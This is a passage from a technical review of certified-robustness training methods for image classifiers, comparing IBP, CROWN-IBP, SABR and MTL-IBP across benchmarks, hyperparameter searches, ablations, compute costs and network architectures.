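| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
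| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

CTBench aims for high certified accuracy, and the search's highest certified accuracy is above CTBench's in ten of the twelve rows, equal in one and lower in one. Some of this could come from the verifier, because the two studies use different programs, and Kaulen and colleagues ran theirs on much faster graphics cards with the same time limit. Their training code seems to give no advantage. In their re-runs of published configurations, the fast verifier certified 50.09% for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 32.33% at 8/255, against the published 51.35% and 34.64%. They also used batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128, to make full use of modern cards, although preliminary experiments had shown that large batches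 hurt certified training, and they did not adopt CTBench's batch-normalisation repairs. Better hyperparameters are therefore the most likely reason for most of the gains.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's single network beats SABR's on both natural and certified accuracy in the original papers, and again in CTBench. However, the two methods' Pareto fronts cross. One SABR network reaches 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, which beats the MTL-IBP network with the highest natural accuracy on both (81.54% and 62.82%). MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but by only 12 test images. Among the networks that Kaulen and colleagues list, MTL-IBP therefore wins under CTBench's rule, while SABR wins under the rule of De Palma and colleagues, which adds the two accuracies (146.07 against 144.41).

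Even the hypervolume ranking of MTL-IBP and SABR seems to depend on the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues report 0.482 for MTL-IBP and 0.475 for SABR, evidently using the fast verifier's figures. With complete verification, the three SABR networks they list cover 0.535 on their own, while MTL-IBP's front can cover at most 0.527, given its two ends and the one network listed between them.

CROWN-IBP improved the most at this radius. One of its networks reaches 76.33% natural and 60.94% certified accuracy, 8.73 and 3.83 points above CTBench's. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because CTBench runs a version of CROWN-IBP that needs less compute, while Kaulen and colleagues went back to separate bounds for each class on CIFAR-10 because these generally worked better. IBP, whose loss has no such variants, gained 1.69 points of natural accuracy at the same certified accuracy.

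On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the combined front, the Pareto front of all their networks taken together. Their highest certified accuracies lie within one point of each other. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are better for users who want high natural accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP for those who want higher certified accuracy. The first half of that conclusion is less secure, because MTL-IBP's front stops at 58.82% natural accuracy with $\alpha = 0.216$, although the search allowed values down to 0.001, which should give higher natural accuracy. The 300 trials may not have explored that region well.

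On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP reaches 39.75% natural and 30.67% certified accuracy, 3.78 and 2.94 points above CTBench. SABR gains far more, with increases of 10.03 points in natural and 7.90 in certified accuracy. The search selected SABR box sizes of 0.001 and 0.002, even smaller than De Palma's, which is further evidence that CTBench's SABR network was badly tuned on this dataset. MTL-IBP's $\alpha$ also ended up at the bottom of its range, and its front is close to a single point, with just two nearly identical networks.

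On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues' automated search found a plain IBP network with 94.00% certified accuracy, slightly above the best of any method in CTBench (93.95%). But the search can also miss good configurations that others have already found. The CROWN-IBP networks they list for this setting have at most 93.25% certified accuracy, and CTBench's CROWN-IBP network has higher natural and certified accuracy than all of them.

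The combined fronts cover only the methods in the study, so they omit De Palma's CC-Dist. A published CC-Dist network reaches 81.55% natural and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255, which dominates several of the SABR and MTL-IBP networks above. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist reaches 43.78% natural and 27.88% certified accuracy, which dominates every listed SABR network with more than 25% natural and less than 27.88% certified accuracy. State-of-the-art claims based on these fronts therefore apply only to the older methods.

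### How far IBP is behind MTL-IBP

IBP is the simplest of the four methods and MTL-IBP the newest, so the gap between them is a rough measure of progress. The table gives MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points, as reported in the original papers, CTBench and the Pareto study. For the Pareto study, the table compares the networks with the highest certified accuracy, which is the closest match to CTBench's aim.

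| Setting | Measure | Original papers | CTBench | Pareto study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | certified | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.62 |
| | natural | 13.27 | 11.33 | 9.92 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | certified | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| | natural | 4.41 | 5.77 | 0.89 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | certified | 8.22 | 7.91 | 8.85 |
| | natural | 11.64 | 9.20 | 7.83 |

Most of the lead in certified accuracy at small radii remains after better tuning. At 2/255 it shrinks by about a sixth, and CTBench and the Pareto study agree closely on the size of the lead even though they used different code, searches and verifiers. On TinyImageNet the lead is larger in the Pareto study than in the original papers, because MTL-IBP gained 4.58 points over its published score while IBP gained 3.95. Tuning the old baseline better doesn't always narrow the gap, because the new method may have been under-tuned too.

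At 8/255, the lead in certified accuracy was always small. All three figures are below half a point, and Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point from earlier results as insignificant. The Pareto study has a larger effect on MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in natural accuracy, which falls from 4.41 points to 0.89 when both methods are at their highest certified accuracy. Some of that fall reflects the choice of network, since MTL-IBP also has one with 54.18% natural and 35.27% certified accuracy, which is 3.20 points ahead of IBP in natural accuracy and 0.08 behind in certified accuracy.

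CROWN-IBP came much closer to the newer methods at 2/255. Its certified accuracy was 9.27 points below MTL-IBP's in the published scores, 7.30 below in CTBench and 3.67 below in the Pareto study. It is still 8.47 points behind on TinyImageNet, where Kaulen and colleagues did not report reverting to the separate bounds.

These results only partly match the paper's abstract, which says that earlier advances are "less pronounced than assumed". The paper's conclusion is more precise, stating that progress has been marginal at large radii but more pronounced than assumed at small ones, especially in natural accuracy. The table supports the claim about large radii. It supports the claim about small radii for certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but not for the natural accuracy gap between IBP and MTL-IBP, which shrank in both small-radius settings.

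### What the protocol costs

Kaulen and colleagues ran each job on one Nvidia H100 GPU, so their running times in hours equal GPU hours. The sums below cover all four methods on the standard seven-layer network.

| Setting | Search (GPU hours) | Complete verification (GPU hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | 877 | 3,883 | 4,760 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | 1,253 | 1,605 | 2,859 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | 5,397 | 1,714 | 7,111 |
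| All three | 7,528 | 7,202 | 14,730 |

One card would need about 20 months for this. Kaulen and colleagues concede that fair evaluation could limit the field to groups with large computing facilities, but reply that their budget is comparable to CTBench's (up to 250 evaluations). That is true of the number of training runs, but it mainly shows that fair comparison already took a lot of computing.

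A group with a new method does not have to repeat the whole study. It can compare its method with the released networks and run only its own search. For a method that needs as much compute as MTL-IBP, that search takes about 4,070 GPU hours over the three settings, or 170 days on one GPU, which is still a lot for a small laboratory. At 2/255, where verification takes most of the compute, lowering the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 cut MTL-IBP's verification about sixfold, from 1,311 hours to 208, and left the front largely unchanged. This is less than the tenfold saving that Kaulen and colleagues mention, but it reduces the method's total compute in this setting from about 1,550 GPU hours to 445.

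Cutting the number of trials is riskier because the methods don't improve at the same speed. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's hypervolume was 9% larger than SABR's after 50 trials per seed, but only 1% larger after 100. A group that stopped at 50 would have reported MTL-IBP as the clear winner. SABR's hypervolume grew 9% over the last 50 trials and may still have been rising.

Giving every method 300 trials, as in this example, may not be fair, since 300 trials are not the same amount of tuning for each. SABR and MTL-IBP have 14 hyperparameters to search, while IBP has 12. Trials also take different amounts of compute. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's search took 318 GPU hours and IBP's took 96, so an equal budget in GPU hours would have given IBP more than three times as many trials. Neither equal trials nor equal GPU hours is obviously the right basis for comparison, and the study tried only equal trials.

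Varying a single hyperparameter also produces a front, with far fewer training runs. Kaulen and colleagues took the published MTL-IBP configuration for each CIFAR-10 radius, kept everything else fixed and trained networks with 20 values of $\alpha$ between $10^{-6}$ and 1. Measured with the fast verifier, the automated search did better than this sweep at 2/255 but was only competitive at 8/255, and it used 15 times as many training runs. They point out that the sweep needs a good configuration to start from, and that finding one takes expertise and many runs. This is a fair objection for a new method or dataset, but for an established method, 20 runs would already show much more than the single network that most papers report.

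## Experiments on schedules, epochs and regularisation

Two configurations from an automated search usually differ in a dozen settings, so comparing them rarely shows which setting caused the difference in results. Experiments that change one part of the training recipe at a time are better for isolating the effect of each part. Most of these experiments vary the length of training, how quickly the perturbation radius increases, or the extra terms in the loss.

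### Why the radius rises gradually

IBP training at the full radius from the first step tends to fail because the interval bounds of an untrained network are enormously wide. Shi and colleagues calculated how fast they widen. Let $\Delta_i$ be the width of the intervals in layer $i$, $n_i$ the number of inputs to each neuron, and $W_i$ the random initial weights. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i)}{\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1})} = \frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W_i|.$$

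Each neuron adds up $n_i$ intervals, scaled by the sizes of its weights, and the preceding ReLU halves their average width. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, each layer therefore widens the intervals by an average factor of $\sqrt{n_i}/4$. In the standard seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, this factor is 1.3 in the first layer and 45 in the first fully connected layer, where each neuron has 32,768 inputs. Together, the six hidden layers widen the intervals by a factor of more than 100,000, before any batch normalisation.

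At radius zero the intervals have no width, so the IBP loss equals the ordinary loss. Raising the radius slowly lets the network learn to classify first and then adjust its weights to keep the intervals narrow. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that the original IBP method did not converge on MNIST at radius 0.4 when the radius rose 2.5 times faster than in the schedule of Gowal and colleagues. Even with the original schedule, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the ordinary test error fell quickly, but for more than 100 epochs the verifier could not certify any test images.

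Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training pushes ReLU neurons into an inactive state, a problem that a short ramp-up makes worse. This happens because a ReLU whose input interval lies entirely below zero always outputs zero, so IBP makes no error there. A network with too many of these dead neurons classifies badly.

Gowal and colleagues raised the radius linearly. On MNIST they trained for 2,000 steps without perturbations, then increased the radius over the next 10,000. Most later work uses a smoothed schedule, in which the radius grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly afterwards. In an 80-epoch ramp-up to 8/255, a linear schedule reaches 2/255 after 20 epochs, while the smoothed one is still below that. Kaulen and colleagues say that the smoothed schedule yields better results. Shi and colleagues used it in all their own runs, so their comparisons don't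 measure its contribution.

### From 3,200 epochs to 160

The total number of epochs fell steeply on CIFAR-10 and has since risen a little.

| Work | MNIST | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 100 | 3,200 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 200 | 3,200 | – |
| Cheaper CROWN-IBP, 2020 | – | 2,000 | 800 |
| Shi and colleagues, 2021 | 70 | 160 | 80 |
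| CTBench, 2025 | 70 | 240 | 160 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 70 | 260 | 160 |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the usual length is now 160 epochs. The 260 epochs at 8/255 come from the MTL-IBP paper.

Shi and colleagues estimated that their 160 epochs take 2.6 hours on one graphics card. The equivalent times, based on published running times, are 45 hours for Gowal and colleagues' schedule, 58 for the 2020 CROWN-IBP and 101 for Zhang and colleagues' original. The new regularisers add only about 9% to the running time of plain IBP.

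To see how much accuracy the shorter schedules lose, Shi and colleagues trained the same network with batch normalisation after every layer for 70 and for 160 epochs. The table converts their reported errors to accuracies. Each cell gives natural and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent, averaged over five runs, with interval bounds used for certification.

| Method | 70 epochs | 160 epochs | Certified points lost by shortening |
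|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 41.28 / 30.12 | 46.20 / 32.99 | 2.87 |
| CROWN-IBP (cheaper version) | 36.81 / 28.71 | 41.24 / 30.33 | 1.62 |
| IBP with new initialisation and regularisers | 43.36 / 31.19 | 48.28 / 34.42 | 3.23 |

The improved IBP loses the most certified accuracy when training is cut to 70 epochs, although Shi and colleagues designed it for short schedules. Its lead over plain IBP is larger at 160 epochs (1.43 points) than at 70 (1.07), so the changes seem to improve IBP in general, not only on short schedules. The comparison can't separate the effect of the ramp-up from that of total length, because the longer schedule has both a longer ramp-up (80 epochs against 20) and more epochs at the full radius (79 against 49).

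CROWN-IBP appears to lose little certified accuracy between 160 and 70 epochs, but much more between 2,000 and 160. Its 2020 version reached 33.38% after 2,000 epochs, about three points more than the 30.33% here. The older network also lacked batch normalisation on its fully connected layer, which should have lowered its accuracy, so the true loss from shorter training may be larger. Plain IBP shows no such loss on MNIST at radius 0.4, where it certified 87.97% after 70 epochs, against 87.94% for Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP after 200.

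Using the same short schedule for every method therefore favours IBP over the less computationally demanding version of CROWN-IBP. This makes shorter training a more plausible reason for CROWN-IBP's lower score at 8/255 in CTBench. CTBench and the study by Kaulen and colleagues both fixed the total number of epochs in each setting. The 2026 search could divide those epochs differently between the phases, but neither study can show whether a method would have gained from more epochs.

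### What initialisation, regularisers and batch normalisation recovered

Shi and colleagues' initialisation draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$. Since the average absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, the widening ratio becomes

$$\frac{n_i}{2}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n_i} = 1.$$

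The intervals therefore start out with roughly the same width in every layer. The calculation leaves out batch normalisation, which rescales every layer and weakens the effect. In a network with batch normalisation, the initialisation reduced the logarithm of the total widening from 16.29 to 11.56 in the first epoch, but the advantage shrank to less than one unit within a few epochs.

Of the two regularisers, one penalises layers whose intervals are too wide compared with the input's:

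$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tightness}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}\Big(\tau - \frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of hidden layers, the widths are averages over the current batch, and $\tau = 0.5$. A layer adds nothing if its intervals are at most twice as wide as the input's. If they are four times as wide, the bracket is $0.5 - 0.25$, and dividing by $\tau$ gives a contribution of 0.5 to the average. The other regulariser compares how much the always-active and the always-inactive neurons contribute to each layer's mean and variance, and penalises ratios outside the range from 0.5 to 2. Both regularisers have the weight $\lambda_0(1-\epsilon/\epsilon_{\text{train}})$, which falls to zero when the radius $\epsilon$ reaches its final value $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$.

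In an ablation, a series of runs in which components are switched on or off, Shi and colleagues measured each change separately. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again as means of five runs:

| Components | 70 epochs (%) | 160 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 29.82 | 30.57 |
| After convolutions only | 28.88 | 30.79 |
| After every hidden layer | 30.12 | 32.99 |
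| Same, with new initialisation | 30.40 | 32.37 |
| Same, with both regularisers | 30.71 | 33.66 |
| Same, with initialisation and both regularisers | 31.19 | 34.42 |

At 160 epochs, batch normalisation accounts for 2.42 of the 3.85 points gained, and nearly all of that comes from the hidden fully connected layer. The initialisation lowers certified accuracy by 0.62 points on its own, but adds 0.76 when the regularisers are present. Standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation shrinks the network's outputs and so hampers training in the earliest epochs, which are close to ordinary training.

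Batch normalisation also reduced the share of always-inactive neurons, from 90.57% to 75.90% in a further test with the initialisation and regularisers switched on. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation each helped on its own, and doing both helped most.

Shi and colleagues describe their method as not very sensitive to the regularisers' weight, which is true for moderate changes. Certified accuracy was 34.42% at a weight of 0.5 and 34.58% at 1, but only 33.56% at 0.1 and 33.09% at 2, hardly better than batch normalisation alone. A poor weight can therefore cancel most of the gain from the initialisation and regularisers.

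They also tried the changes on CROWN-IBP. Batch normalisation raised certified accuracy from 31.98% to 33.07% in the version with a separate bound per class, and from 23.89% to 31.2% in the version that needs less computation. The initialisation and regularisers made no significant difference to either, perhaps because CROWN-IBP's bounds are already tighter and favour inactive neurons less. All later methods in these comparisons use the full recipe, which Shi and colleagues developed on plain IBP.

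### Kappa and beta

Gowal and colleagues lowered $\kappa$, the weight of the natural loss, from 1 to 0 or 0.5 as they increased the radius. Shi and colleagues left out the natural loss after the warm-up. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues also ended up using no natural loss for the two older methods.

Kaulen and colleagues made the start and end values of $\kappa$ searchable and concluded that abandoning the transition had hurt IBP and CROWN-IBP. The IBP networks they list give some idea of why. The search defines the end value as the start value multiplied by the factor listed in this table. The last column gives the training radius as a multiple of the evaluation radius.

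| Setting | Selected for | Natural / certified (%) | $\kappa$, start to end | Training radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 2/255 | natural | 75.26 / 54.29 | 0.98 to 0.89 | 1.25 |
| | certified | 69.18 / 55.99 | 0.26 to 0.18 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255 | natural | 62.20 / 28.33 | 0.96 to 0.72 | 1.01 |
| | certified | 50.98 / 35.35 | 0.71 to 0.46 | 1.47 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255 | natural | 34.24 / 20.79 | 0.93 to 0.93 | 1.40 |
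| | certified | 31.92 / 21.82 | 1.00 to 0.87 | 1.03 |

The natural loss keeps a substantial weight to the end of training in almost every case, and in one network its weight never changes. This supports including a natural loss, but is weaker evidence that its weight has to decline during the ramp-up. On CIFAR-10, the benefit is mainly in natural accuracy, since the networks selected for certified accuracy certify hardly more images than CTBench's. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and so had little reason to choose a positive $\kappa$, so the two studies don't really conflict. On TinyImageNet, both accuracies improved, by 5.15 and 2.00 points.

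Retraining one of these networks with $\kappa$ set to zero and everything else unchanged would directly test whether dropping $\kappa$ does harm. Kaulen and colleagues report no such run, although an IBP trial at 2/255 takes them only about 20 minutes. The harm is a reasonable inference from the search, but it has not been measured.

In CROWN-IBP's certified loss, $\beta$ is the weight on the tighter bound. Zhang and colleagues always start it at 1 because interval bounds are very loose early in training. Its final value determines whether training ends on the tighter bound or on IBP. In Shi and colleagues' main experiments, $\beta$ falls to zero as the perturbation radius rises, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the experiments as keeping it at 1.

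The best final value depends on the radius. At 2/255, Shi and colleagues certified 51.72% of images when CROWN-IBP moved to interval bounds, and 56.39% when it kept the tighter bounds throughout and computed them separately for each class. Keeping a version of the tighter bounds that takes less computation gave only 39.56%. The 2026 search also computed bounds separately for each class on CIFAR-10, and its results agree with the first comparison. The networks it lists have final values between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255, but at most 0.06 at 8/255. Tighter bounds evidently aren't always better to train on. Shi and colleagues cite research that attributes this to less smooth training losses, which are harder to minimise.

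### The L1 penalty and the training radius

The $L_1$ penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights, times a small constant, to the loss. Mao and colleagues increased the constant until accuracy on training and validation images roughly matched. In their ablation for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy peaked at 55.99%, then fell to 55.01% and 54.11% as the constant increased further. The best constant gains only 0.54 points over no penalty, which is about the largest standard deviation between seeds that Kaulen and colleagues observed. The drop of 1.88 points from the best constant to the largest is more convincing, and it leaves certified accuracy lower than with no penalty.

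The 2026 search reached the same 55.99% with an $L_1$ weight of $8.7\times10^{-7}$, below the smallest positive value in CTBench's grid. It also used a small natural-loss weight, while CTBench trained its IBP network without one. The $L_1$ penalty therefore does not need precise tuning for this method and setting. For SABR and MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, the search selected $L_1$ weights around $10^{-5}$, more than ten times as large.

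Training against a larger radius than the one used for evaluation is another form of regularisation. The network learns to keep its prediction the same over a wider ball, which should leave some margin on unseen images at the smaller radius. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained at 0.2 for evaluation at 0.1 and at 0.4 for evaluation at 0.3. Shi and colleagues did the same to reduce overfitting, but on CIFAR-10 they found that the customary extra 10% made little difference and dropped it.

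Kaulen and colleagues found that the training radius strongly affected IBP at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, and that larger values raised certified accuracy. At 8/255, their IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was trained at 1.47 times the evaluation radius, or about 11.7/255. But the table above shows the opposite pattern on TinyImageNet, where the network selected for natural accuracy has the larger factor (1.40 against 1.03). The two networks also differ in $\kappa$, learning rate and ramp-up length, any of which could outweigh the effect of the radius. A larger training radius favours certified accuracy and a larger $\kappa$ favours natural accuracy, so different combinations of the two can give similar networks. Shi and colleagues' result for a 10% larger radius doesn't rule out gains from combining a larger factor with a natural loss.

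### What importance scores can show

To find out which hyperparameters mattered most, Kaulen and colleagues analysed their trials with fANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance. The method fits a model that predicts accuracy from the hyperparameters, then splits the predictions into an overall mean, an effect for each hyperparameter alone, and effects of combinations:

$$\hat f(\lambda) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(\lambda_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(\lambda_j,\lambda_k) + \dots$$

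The importance of hyperparameter $j$ is the share of total variance due to its own effect, $\text{Var}(f_j)/\text{Var}(\hat f)$. Kaulen and colleagues computed it separately for natural and certified accuracy.

| Method | Influential hyperparameters | What the better configurations used |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | start and end of $\kappa$ in every setting; training radius at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet | larger $\kappa$, with longer warm-up and ramp-up |
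| CROWN-IBP | $\kappa$ in every setting; final $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 | high $\beta$ at 2/255, near zero at 8/255; weaker ramp-up regularisers on TinyImageNet |
| SABR | size of the small box in every setting; attack steps and attack radius; training radius | longer ramp-up on CIFAR-10, shorter on TinyImageNet |
| MTL-IBP | $\alpha$ in every setting; training and attack radius in many | more warm-up epochs at 2/255; smaller $\alpha$ and scaled radii on TinyImageNet |

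For each method, the parameter that balances natural or adversarial loss against certified loss is among the most important, as expected, since it was designed to control that trade-off. The more useful findings concern settings that earlier researchers mostly left at standard values, such as the training radius and warm-up length. Earlier work used at most one warm-up epoch, while the listed MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 use four or five.

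These scores are better evidence of cause than an ordinary correlation, because the search program sets each hyperparameter, so no outside factor determines both the setting and the result. But they have several limitations.

A setting's score depends on the range searched. If a setting affects accuracy roughly linearly, tripling its range multiplies the variance it causes by nine. The learning rate could vary from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ here, and a setting can score highly only because its extreme values ruin training, even if it makes little difference between good networks. A score also doesn't show whether increasing a setting helps or hurts, so this has to be determined from the configurations themselves.

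Scores for individual hyperparameters can miss interactions entirely. Suppose that certified accuracy is 34% when exactly one of $\kappa$ and the training radius is high, and 30% when both are high or both are low. Averaged over the other hyperparameter, accuracy is 32% at both the high and low values of each, so each scores zero even though changing either one alone always moves accuracy by four points. Kaulen and colleagues stress that such interactions are common in their search, so these scores are an incomplete guide.

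The 300 trials per method and setting are also few for so many hyperparameters. The optimiser concentrates most of them on promising regions, so elsewhere the importance scores depend largely on the fitted model's extrapolation. Each trial ran once, so some of the variation between trials is noise. The search measured certified accuracy with fast verifiers, whose ranking of the networks on MTL-IBP's front at 2/255 agreed only weakly with that from complete verification (a rank correlation of 0.33 over ten networks).

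Kaulen and colleagues use the scores partly to explain why their configurations beat published ones. The scores can't establish this explanation, because they describe variation across the whole search space, not the difference between two particular configurations. Explaining that difference would require starting from the published configuration and changing one setting at a time towards the new one, with several seeds per step. Where settings interact, the effect of each change depends on the order, so the changes would have to be tested in more than one order. Shi and colleagues' ablation comes closest to this design, and in it the initialisation looked harmful or helpful depending on whether the regularisers were already in place.

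## Experiments that change the network

Nearly all the tuning studies and ablations above used one network, the seven-layer CNN7. Their rankings hold for other networks only if changing the network affects every method about equally. Several teams have varied the network's depth, width or type, but usually with only a few of the methods.

### The standard network

CNN7 has five convolutional and two fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and a stride of 2 moves them two pixels at a time, which halves the height and width of the output. This is the layout that Kaulen and colleagues list, with the sizes it implies for a CIFAR-10 image:

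| Layer | Type | Output size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 32×32×64 | 1,792 |
| 2 | 64 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 32×32×64 | 36,928 |
| 3 | 128 filters of 3×3, stride 2 | 16×16×128 | 73,856 |
| 4 | 128 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 16×16×128 | 147,584 |
| 5 | 128 filters of 3×3, stride 1 | 16×16×128 | 147,584 |
| 6 | fully connected | 512 | 16,777,728 |
| 7 | fully connected | 10 (one per class) | 5,130 |

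Batch normalisation and a ReLU follow each of the first six layers. The network has about 17.2 million parameters, almost 98% of them in layer 6, and about 230,000 ReLUs.

The seven-layer design existed before it became the standard. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* traces it to the IBP and CROWN-IBP papers of 2018 and 2019, which also trained many smaller networks. COLT and IBP-R used a four-layer network. COLT trains a network layer by layer, and IBP-R adds IBP to adversarial training as a light regulariser.

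Shi and colleagues took CNN7 from the 2020 paper on the cheaper CROWN-IBP, along with Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, two networks whose blocks add their input back to their output. They put batch normalisation after every layer of all three. These are their mean certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 epochs, in percent:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP (cheaper version) | IBP with new initialisation and regularisers |
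|---|---|---|---|
| CNN7 | 32.99 | 30.33 | 34.42 |
| Wide-ResNet | 32.55 | 29.93 | 34.09 |
| ResNeXt | 31.72 | 28.74 | 33.09 |

CNN7 was the best of the three, and later researchers adopted it along with the rest of the recipe. The methods rank in the same order on all three networks. The improved IBP also came first in all 15 combinations of network, dataset and schedule that Shi and colleagues report in their main results. But on TinyImageNet, the other two methods swapped places on every network when the ramp-up increased from 10 epochs to 20.

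### Why researchers share one network

Using the same network keeps scores comparable, and Mao and colleagues chose CNN7 for CTBench to match recent literature. The network should also be of moderate size because the running time of the best verifiers grows exponentially with network size. Branch and bound splits only the ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative, typically about 1% in certifiably trained networks. For CNN7 that is still about 2,300 per image, and doubling the number of filters doubles the number of ReLUs.

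However, the ranking may partly reflect how well each method suits CNN7. The next experiment found that IBP's own results were best at about this depth, so the network may suit methods that rely on interval bounds. Some methods with tighter bounds need too much computation to train CNN7.

### Width and depth

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* explains the effect of the network's shape through tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all reachable outputs divided by the width of IBP's box. For example, if two hidden neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ and the output adds them, the output is $2x_1$. For inputs between −1 and 1, it lies in $[-2,2]$, but IBP gives $[-4,4]$, so the tightness is 0.5.

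For two linear layers with random initial weights and $d$ neurons between them, the expected tightness is

$$\tau(d) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\big)}{d\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2d}},$$

or 0.056 for $d=500$. With $L$ linear layers, the tightness is at most $\tau(d)^{\lfloor L/2\rfloor}$, where $d$ is the size of the narrowest hidden layer. If every hidden layer has 500 neurons, this limit is about 0.00018 for seven layers. Going to nine layers lowers it 18-fold, while doubling the width lowers it only 2.8-fold.

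IBP training has to compensate for this looseness by pushing the weights towards patterns that avoid cancellation, which restricts what the network can learn. Deeper networks therefore need more of this regularisation than wider ones. Width also helps after training, because a layer as wide as its input can pass every value on unchanged. A layer with fewer neurons than inputs has to mix them, which widens the intervals even when no information about the images is lost.

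The paper tested this by training networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measuring the share of training images that interval bounds could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell up to seven layers and then rose, which the paper interprets as stronger regularisation. As the width of CNN7 increased from half to 16 times the standard, the share kept rising, but by less each time. Both experiments used only IBP and measured fit to the training images, so they don't establish the best depth for SABR or MTL-IBP on test images.

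The authors did measure test accuracy for wider networks, using the complete verifier MN-BaB:

| Setting | Method | Standard CNN7 (%) | Wider CNN7 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 0.1, 4× width | IBP | 98.10 | 98.23 | 0.13 |
| | SABR | 98.20 | 98.32 | 0.12 |
| MNIST 0.3, 4× width | IBP | 93.26 | 93.35 | 0.09 |
| | SABR | 93.38 | 93.85 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 2/255, 2× width | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 | 0.33 |
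| | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 | 1.16 |
| | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 8/255, 2× width | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 | −0.19 |
| | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 | 0.83 |
| TinyImageNet 1/255, 2× width | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 | 0.46 |
| | SABR | 21.21 | 21.36 | 0.15 |

The paper states that extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but IBP at 8/255 got slightly worse. Only two of the ten gains exceed half a percentage point. The paper argues that such gains are as large as several years of progress in training methods, which is fair for the large radii. SABR's gain of 0.47 points on MNIST at radius 0.3 is nearly as large as the best methods' published lead over IBP in that setting (0.52). A researcher who trained a new method on a wide network and quoted baselines from the standard one could easily mistake the effect of width for an improvement in the training method.

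Widening the network also reversed one ranking. At 8/255, IBP was 0.05 points ahead of SABR on the standard network and 0.97 points behind on the wide one.

### Separate tuning for each network

In the experiments on width, it is hard to rule out that one network had better hyperparameters than the other. Kaulen and colleagues reduced this problem by running their automated search separately on CNN5, CNN9, a narrow CNN7 and a wide CNN7, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The narrow CNN7 has half as many filters as the standard one and about 8.5 million parameters, while the wide CNN7 has twice as many filters as the standard one and about 35 million parameters. Both keep the standard fully connected layer of 512 neurons.

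For each method, Kaulen and colleagues combined the Pareto fronts of all the networks. Wide CNN7 did very well across the range of trade-offs, as the earlier paper would predict, but other networks also appear on the combined fronts. Standard CNN7 networks make up more than half of SABR's front, and most of them have high certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's front includes three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5, CROWN-IBP's also includes a CNN5, and IBP's has a single standard CNN7 that is about as good as the wide ones. Kaulen and colleagues mention no CNN9 on any front, which fits the finding that depth beyond seven layers doesn't help.

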